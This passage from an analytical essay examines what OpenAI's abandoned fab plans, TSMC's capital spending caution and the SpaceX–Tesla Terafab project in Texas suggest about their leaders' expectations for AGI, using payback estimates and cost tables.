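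- At 50,000 wafers a month and $30,000 a wafer, the fabs would have to sell about $650 billion of wafers a year, more than the whole chip industry's sales in 2023. OpenAI, the proposed main customer, expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, about a fifth of what a single fab would need to sell.

The American government also objected to chip factories in the Gulf, partly because it feared Chinese influence there, and OpenAI shifted its attention to sites in the United States. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had ever pursued a project worth trillions, and said such a sum might be needed, at most, over several decades.

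The $7 trillion total looks less strange now, because the five largest AI spenders would invest that much in a little over nine years at their forecast rate for 2026. Building 36 fabs in a few years would still be far beyond the industry's capacity.

### Why OpenAI gave up the fabs

Reuters' *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) reported that OpenAI had dropped the factories "for now" because they would cost too much and take too long. The company would instead design its own chips, work that later led to Jalapeño. It had a team of about 20 people, and Broadcom had helped it secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

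Altman's public timeline didn't require the change, though a company that expected AGI soon might well prefer a chip that takes three years to a fab that takes six to eight years to pay back. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he published a month before the Reuters report, he wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away but could take longer. Two to three thousand days would put it between 2030 and 2032, when a well-run fab started in 2024 would also have earned back its cost.

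Lack of money explains the choice at least as well. With the earlier model's inputs, each dollar spent on a chip program returns $5.40 in present value if AGI never comes, compared with $1.27 for a fab. If the median date for AGI is five years away and both become worthless when it arrives, the returns are $3.20 and $0.44. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, so even if it thought AGI was a century away, it had good reason to choose the cheaper project with the higher return.

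However, designing a new chip doesn't increase the world's output of wafers, as building fabs would, and Altman had been worried about a general chip shortage. When OpenAI gave up its plan for fabs, it left the foundries to decide how many chips the world would have in 2029.

Altman was still talking about very large sums in August 2025, when he said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). Parts of the old plan also returned in other forms. In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI that aimed to raise memory production to 900,000 wafers a month, equal to the output of 18 fabs of the size used above. Letters of intent are seldom binding, and the memory makers would own the factories.

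That same month, OpenAI also asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. In November, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centers. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees to support new American chip factories but had not formally applied for any.

These later events help to separate the possible reasons for the retreat:

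| Possible reason for dropping the fabs | What OpenAI would then do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would arrive before they paid off | Avoid computing power due after its target date | Planned to install racks through 2029 |
| It had too little money | Support fabs if someone else took the risk | Discussed public loan guarantees for fabs |
| Chipmakers refused to take part | Try again when they became more willing | Signed letters of intent with two memory makers |

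Money and partners look like better explanations. If Altman had thought new fabs would come too late to matter, he would have had little reason to discuss public support for them. But talk of American factories is popular in Washington and required almost nothing of OpenAI, so this is modest evidence. A firm, unsubsidized contract to buy a new fab's output for ten years would be much stronger evidence of a long horizon. Refusing to take part in a fab that others had fully paid for would suggest a short one.

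Even if the original plan had gone ahead, it would have been weak evidence of when OpenAI expected AGI, because others would have provided most of the money, as with the financing for Jalapeño.

### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC does risk its own money. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company spent $29.8 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and that in October it kept its 2026 budget at $60 billion to $64 billion while raising its sales growth forecast to 44%. 张 reports that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027 and that UBS expects $90 billion.

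In January 2026, an analyst asked Wei about the danger of an AI bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said careless spending on this scale would be a "big disaster", so he had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was improving their business. He also checked their finances and concluded that the companies were "very rich". When the analyst asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said he didn't know, although AI demand looked endless to him.

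On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, he said of customers' forecasts that he believes each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive.

Suppose three chip designers each expect to win half of a market for 10 million accelerators. Each forecast is reasonable on its own, but together they add up to 15 million. If the designers also expect TSMC to fill only two thirds of each order, and so ask for 50% more than they want, TSMC receives requests for 22.5 million chips. If it built enough capacity to fill them all, it would be building for more than twice the real demand.

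TSMC therefore checks the forecasts against physical preparations, which are harder to exaggerate. Wei's staff look at whether the data centers are being built and whether the racks, cooling systems and power supplies will be ready, so that the chips don't end up in storage. According to 张, by October TSMC was sending its own teams to inspect American data centers and their electricity supply, and was satisfied with what they found.

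These inspections are a good test of demand for the next year or two, but not for the 2030s, when a fab started now has to earn most of its return. Wei told analysts in July that he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though it might dip before then. By the earlier estimate, a fab that TSMC commits to in 2026 will recover its cost between 2032 and 2034, so TSMC is investing several years beyond the period Wei's forecast covers.

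An early AGI poses less risk to TSMC than to any single AI developer, because TSMC sells to nearly all of them and doesn't need to guess which will win. It can also move production between generations of chips, and is converting some of its 5nm tools to make 3nm chips. An early AGI would hurt TSMC mainly by reducing the world's need for advanced chips.

TSMC has also left itself room to scale back some of its largest plans. When it raised its Arizona plan to $265 billion in July, it gave no firm schedule, and Wei said the timing would depend on the market. Morningstar suspects that TSMC is being vague to stay flexible. Wei also said that TSMC does not finance or invest in its customers, the way some of those customers do with their own.

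### Does caution show doubt about AI?

TSMC is unusually well placed to judge AI demand. It makes more than 90% of the advanced processors in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, so it sees production plans that its customers hide from one another. If TSMC holds back from building more factories, it may not believe what those customers say about AI.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that TSMC "didn't buy the hype", and that its restraint caused today's chip shortage and slowed the AI boom. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and again in 2024, just as ChatGPT was prompting the cloud companies to spend much more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* agrees that the cloud companies would spend even more in 2026 if they could get the chips.

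TSMC and its customers face different risks. A cloud company that buys too few chips may lose customers to a rival. If TSMC builds too few fabs, most of its customers have to wait because few other companies can make their chips, but if it builds too many, it bears the loss alone.

The effect on its decisions can be large. Suppose a fab costs C and would bring in income with a present value of V if demand filled it, but nothing otherwise. TSMC can build now, or wait two years until it knows whether the demand is real. If it waits, it keeps a share s of the business, and the delay reduces the value of the profit by a factor d. Building now is the better choice only if:

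chance that demand fills the fab > C / (V − s · d · (V − C))

The $28 billion fab from the earlier payback estimate brings in $9 billion a year. If that income lasts ten years, starting in year four, V is about $38 billion at a 10% discount rate, and d is 0.82.

| Share of the business TSMC keeps if it waits | How sure it must be to build now |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Half | 82% |
| Nine tenths | 91% |

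A foundry that was 85% sure of the demand would build at once if it had strong competitors. If it had almost none, it would wait, even though it thought its customers were probably right about AI.

TSMC may also profit from the shortage itself. Its 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion. If extra fabs ended the shortage and forced TSMC to cut prices by 5%, it would lose $8.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the new fab would bring in. TSMC doesn't seem to be exploiting the shortage fully, though. Wei said he could not raise prices four- or fivefold without ruining his customers, and joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said in January that recent price increases had only covered inflation. But he also attributed TSMC's high profits partly to full factories, and building slowly makes it easier to keep factories full.

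This defense works better for 2026 than for 2023 and 2024. An analyst suggested in July that demand for TSMC's 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above what it could supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap "very big". By the analyst's numbers, TSMC was missing roughly $5 billion to $8 billion of sales a quarter by the third quarter of 2026. Some of those sales are delayed rather than lost, but a company that had foreseen them would surely have spent more than about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. TSMC evidently wasn't confident then that demand would grow this much. Altman was right about the shortage, although his numbers were impossible.

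TSMC's forecasts have often been too cautious since. In January 2026 it forecast sales growth of close to 30% for the year, but by October it expected 44%, or about $17 billion more in sales. Its spending is no longer so cautious. Wei said in October that TSMC was building nearly 20 factories, and it plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. That is about half the number Altman had asked for, and some are packaging plants. TSMC also forecast in January that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by more than 50% a year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly ninefold overall, and Wei has since said that growth will be stronger than that.

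Like the cloud companies' spending, this forecast doesn't show whether TSMC expects AGI or just very profitable software. If TSMC is still holding back, it may have doubts, or it may be able to let its customers wait. It could afford to spend more, since it had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, about twice its 2026 capital budget.

Stronger competition would be a better test, because TSMC would have to build sooner if customers could go elsewhere, even if its opinion of AI stayed the same. There are already signs of this. In October, Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. TSMC was considering sites in Texas and talking to the backers of Terafab about using their planned factory, which he insisted TSMC would have to run. But AI orders were rising at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether TSMC has become surer of the demand or more worried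 about its rivals.

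## Terafab, the factory planned by SpaceX and Tesla

Unlike Altman, who could not pay for his factories, Elon Musk may be able to pay for at least the start of Terafab. His rocket company, SpaceX, which now also owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX and its partner Tesla, the car company Musk also runs, want to make, package and test processors and memory in a single complex in Texas. They eventually aim to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt (a trillion watts) of power.

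### Two sites in Texas

When Musk announced the project in March 2026, it was planned for a site in Austin at an estimated cost of $20 billion to $25 billion, with no timeline. The project now has two sites. According to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*, Tesla broke ground in April on a research fab beside its Austin car factory, and SpaceX calls this fab a precursor to Terafab. The main production will be in Grimes County, a rural area northwest of Houston, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026).

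The Austin site is further along. Musk told Tesla's investors in October that engineers would start up the equipment there in the first half of 2027 and produce a test chip around May or June, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026). Cherney explains in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (2026) that the test chip will contain SRAM, a memory circuit that manufacturers commonly use to refine a new process. A working test chip would show that the plant can make circuits, but not that it can make large AI processors with an acceptable yield.

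SpaceX was still clearing land in Grimes County in mid-August, according to Basenor's *TERAFAB's First Project*. By December 3 it had filed construction permits, according to *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026). Despite that headline, the permit filings don't show that SpaceX had broken ground.

The difference could be worth billions of dollars because the federal tax credit has a year-end deadline. A company can meet it by doing significant physical work or by spending 5% of the project's cost, which would be $840 million for the first phase in Grimes County. If the whole phase qualified, the credit would be worth $5.9 billion.

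### Where the cost figures come from

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $20–25 billion | Estimate in March 2026 | The Austin site |
| $16.8 billion | State announcement in August | First phase in Grimes County |
| $55 billion | County tax agreement | "Initial" phase in Grimes County |
| $119–122 billion | County filings | All phases |

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) gives the state's figure, along with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million grant. The $55 billion comes from a deal that exempts the project from county property tax for 35 years. In return, SpaceX will pay $10 million upfront and $20 million a year, according to Particle.news' *Grimes County Approves 35-Year Tax Abatement for SpaceX’s Proposed Terafab*. Basenor's *Terafab Construction*, a post by a car accessories company, attributes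 the largest total to county filings and adds that two school districts approved $1.66 billion in tax breaks.

The state and the county both describe a first phase, but the county's figure is more than three times the state's. The state may be counting only the early part of what the county calls the initial phase. A company asking for a tax break has a reason to describe the largest project it might build, so the $119 billion is better read as an upper limit than as planned spending.

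The tax agreement would run until about 2061, but a company would accept its terms even if it cared only about the first ten years, because $20 million a year is only 0.04% of $55 billion.

The first phase's $16.8 billion is also small for the planned floor area, which Area Development's *SpaceX Plans Grimes County, Texas, Terafab Operations* (2026) gives as about 100 million square feet. That comes to $168 per square foot, which would pay for a warehouse but not for a clean room full of tools.

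### What a terawatt a year would take

A gigawatt can power about 800,000 accelerators of the kind OpenAI designed. If each accelerator uses two large pieces of silicon, and 40 of the 60 pieces on a wafer work, a gigawatt of accelerators needs 40,000 wafers. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month could then make enough silicon each year for 15 gigawatts of accelerators.

At that rate, a terawatt a year would take 67 fabs, nearly twice as many as Altman asked for. At $28 billion each, they would cost about $1.9 trillion, excluding memory. The full $119 billion would pay for four fabs, or about 6% of the goal, and the $16.8 billion for a little over half of one fab.

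So the terawatt goal has no budget. Only the first phase, or at most the $55 billion project, is worth comparing with Musk's AGI forecast.

### Intel, TSMC and control of the plant

Terafab's backers will license 14A, Intel's next-generation manufacturing process, instead of developing their own, and Musk's team will build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). The license could save them several years, but 14A is unfinished, so Terafab's schedule depends partly on Intel's. Musk told Tesla analysts that 14A would probably be fairly mature by the time Terafab expanded, according to Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*.

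Musk also talked to TSMC in October. HardverFokusz.hu reports that TSMC would not license its technology but might help build and maintain the plant in exchange for renting capacity there. Wei's condition was that TSMC run the plant. Musk wants to run it himself, according to *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026), though he has suggested subletting clean-room space.

If Musk mainly wanted chips, running his own plant was an expensive way to get them, and TSMC would almost certainly reach a good yield sooner. The choice makes more sense if he wants to decide what the plant makes and how fast it grows, and doesn't trust a foundry to expand quickly enough. To lead the foundry, his companies have hired Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel running fabs in Arizona, according to Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*.

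### What investors have learned

The companies were much more cautious in their filings than Musk was on stage. SpaceX said in its prospectus that Terafab was in its "very early stages" and disclosed no financial terms, Electrek (2026) reports. Neither Tesla nor Intel is obliged to stay in the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. SpaceX gave no date for its first chips and warned that it might not meet its goals for the factory "within the expected timeframes, or at all", according to Blockport. It expected to keep buying much of its computing hardware from other companies.

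Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* counts 51 mentions of Terafab in SpaceX's final prospectus, but only one is in the audited accounts, in a sentence saying that SpaceX had announced a collaboration with Tesla. Tesla had not used the word in any federal filing up to its report for the first quarter of 2026. Intel's only mention was one line in an earnings release. Companies have to disclose large binding contracts, so there were probably none for Terafab in spring 2026.

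Later evidence is mixed. HardverFokusz.hu relays reports that the project has begun ordering tools from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. ASML matters most because it is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. When an analyst asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries, Cherney reports. His reply suggests there are some orders, but it doesn't show how large they are or whether SpaceX could cancel them.

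Spending on Terafab so far seems small, and neither company's reported spending suggests that it is equipping a fab. In August an analyst asked how much capital Terafab would need, and SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, gave no figure (SpaceX (2026)). SpaceX invested $18.4 billion in the second quarter, of which $15.8 billion went to AI computing. Johnsen said the rest paid for rockets, satellites and ground stations, and he didn't mention a chip factory. Tesla spent $4.7 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, compared with the roughly $7.5 billion analysts had expected (苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

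SpaceX could easily afford the first phase. Its capital spending in the third quarter exceeded its revenue of $14.6 billion by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), for a total of about $19.6 billion. The $16.8 billion is less than SpaceX spent in that quarter. Spread over three years, it would take about 7% of SpaceX's capital spending at the current rate, and the $55 billion phase, spread over five years, would take 14%.

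### When Terafab could deliver and pay back

Musk's target for volume production is the third quarter of 2028. He said this was "at least in the set of possible outcomes", put "big error bars" on it and called the schedule insanely fast. It isn't clear whether the target refers to Austin or to Grimes County. If construction in Grimes County began on December 3, 2026, the quarter would end 667 days later, which is close to the historical average for building fabs in Taiwan and about two months faster than the American average. A first-time operator would have to match that pace while using one of the most difficult processes yet attempted.

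Another estimate comes from Musk's past delays. In June 2024 he expected Tesla's AI5 chip in the second half of 2025, but by late 2025 he had moved volume production to 2027, so the wait roughly doubled. Tesla unveiled its new Roadster in 2017 for sale in 2020 and now plans to start making it in 2028, as 苏 reports. If the time from October 2026 to Terafab's target also doubled, volume production would start in mid-2030.

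Musk's companies are much better at putting up buildings. Tesla's Shanghai factory started making cars within a year of groundbreaking, and SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026. Terafab's building may well go up quickly too, but the slow part of a fab is raising the yield, which neither company has done before.

The table below applies Musk's schedule and Wei's usual estimates to a $28 billion fab, counting from December 2026. It assumes the fab gets the whole tax credit and, on Musk's schedule, takes a year to reach full output.

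| | Musk's schedule | Usual pace of foundries |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production begins | third quarter of 2028 | 2029–2030 |
| Full output | 2029 | 2030–2031 |
| Payback if it keeps half its revenue | 2031 | 2032–2033 |
| Payback if it keeps a quarter | 2033 | 2034–2035 |

The last row is the most realistic for a newcomer, at least at first, and the right-hand column is more likely than the left, so a payback date around 2035 seems a fair guess. It could easily be later, since even the right-hand column assumes that Terafab is as quick as an experienced foundry.

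### What Musk expects of AI

On the August call, Musk said he wasn't sure there would be anything digital that AI couldn't do by the end of 2027. AI that capable would be close to AGI as defined here, since nearly all mental work can be done on a computer. However, he hedged the remark and was commenting on the current trend.

In April 2024 Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years. That forecast was too early, although it was probably closer than most people thought at the time. If he discounts his own AI forecasts the way he discounts his factory dates, he might privately expect AGI in 2028 or 2029.

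Even then, Terafab would produce few or no chips before AGI, so almost all of its return would depend on what its chips were worth afterwards. The earlier fab model shows what share of its normal benefit a $28 billion fab would have to keep if AGI arrived before the fab opened in late 2030. The model uses ten years of income and a 10% discount rate.

| Operator | Without the tax credit | With the full credit |
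|---|---|---|
| Experienced, keeps half its revenue | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Newcomer, keeps a quarter | 1.47 | 0.95 |

Without the credit, a newcomer would lose money even if AGI never came, because its income would be worth $19 billion today against a cost of $28 billion. With the credit, it would barely break even. An investor who expected ordinary demand would therefore leave chipmaking to TSMC. If Musk builds Terafab and expects to make money on it, he must think the chips will be worth more than they are now, or that he couldn't get them any other way.

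Inferring one person's beliefs is also safer here than in the other cases, because a skeptical board could not easily overrule Musk. SpaceX warned investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would control every matter needing shareholder approval, including the election of the board. However, the money comes largely from other people.

### Four explanations

SpaceX is buying computing power as fast as it can, which Musk would have little reason to do if he expected AGI later than he says. He might still expect that, since a fab that pays back in 2035 would fit a later date. SpaceX expects to go from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to between 5 and 10 a year later, probably nearer 10. Johnsen said new spending on computing was paying back in less than a year. SpaceX is filling its data centers first, as Patel argues a believer in early AGI should.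 The first phase of Terafab takes very little away from that effort, because it costs as much as 0.4 gigawatts of computing power, at about $40 billion per gigawatt.

Musk's statements fit better with a belief that demand is almost unlimited. He told analysts that memory output was growing by 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. He also thought that even the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, might one day run AI as useful as a human engineer. If so, old chips would keep their value after AGI. But Musk, like Friar at OpenAI, has to assume that use will grow faster than efficiency.

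The terawatt goal makes sense only on that assumption. A terawatt is about twice the average electric power that the United States uses, and Terafab would add a terawatt of computing every year. To power it, Musk proposes putting data centers in orbit, where they can run on sunlight. SpaceX is building a 1.1-million-square-foot factory near Austin to make solar cells for them, according to The Real Deal (2026), and plans to launch its first AI satellites in 2027. Musk also talked about factories on the moon that would launch enough computing to dwarf Earth's economy.

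Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that SpaceX had warned investors that orbital data centers rely on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. The first satellites will carry Nvidia's chips, and SpaceX said in August that it had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia. SpaceX therefore doesn't need Terafab for its orbital plans for at least the next two years.

Security of supply is a more ordinary motive. Musk called Terafab essential for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and SpaceX said in its prospectus that it had no long-term contracts with many of its chip suppliers. But cars and robots would not need a factory of this size. Tesla delivers about 2 million cars a year. At two chips per car and 100 usable chips per wafer, they would need about 7% of one fab's output. Ten million robots a year, also with two chips each, would need another third of it. Concern about supply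 could therefore justify the first phase, but not $55 billion, and a firm contract with Intel or TSMC would meet the same need with less risk.

The last explanation is that Terafab helped sell shares. Electrek calls the timing suspicious: Musk announced the project in March, Intel joined in April, and SpaceX filed its prospectus in May with Terafab in the summary. SpaceX reportedly wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026). That was 94 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were paying almost entirely for future growth. If the announcement raised the valuation by 1%, it was worth $17.5 billion to shareholders, more than the first phase would cost.

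This motive explains the announcement better than the later work. After the share sale, SpaceX still negotiated tax deals, cleared land and filed permits. But those steps cost little, and the motive remained after June because SpaceX still benefited from an exciting project. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August the shares had lost about half their peak value and some insiders would soon be free to sell.

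The explanations differ most in what they predict about spending from 2027 onward:

| If the main reason is | Musk's companies will probably |
|---|---|
| A late date for AGI | Build at a steady pace and put less into data centers |
| Vast demand after AGI | Order tools for several fabs and speed up as AI improves |
| Chips for cars and robots | Finish about one fab, or drop it if a foundry guarantees supply |
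| A story for investors | Make test chips in Austin and keep announcing, with few firm orders |

The best explanation of the plan is that Musk expects vast demand, because no other explanation requires close to a terawatt and this one matches what he says elsewhere. But he hasn't spent much on the plan yet. Tools are about three quarters of a fab's cost, or $12.6 billion for the first phase, and SpaceX can probably put off much of that bill until 2028. By then Musk will have seen the Austin test chips and will know whether his forecast for the end of 2027 was right. Until SpaceX or Tesla reports tool orders of that size that it can't cancel, Terafab is mostly an inexpensive way to keep open the choice of building a factory.
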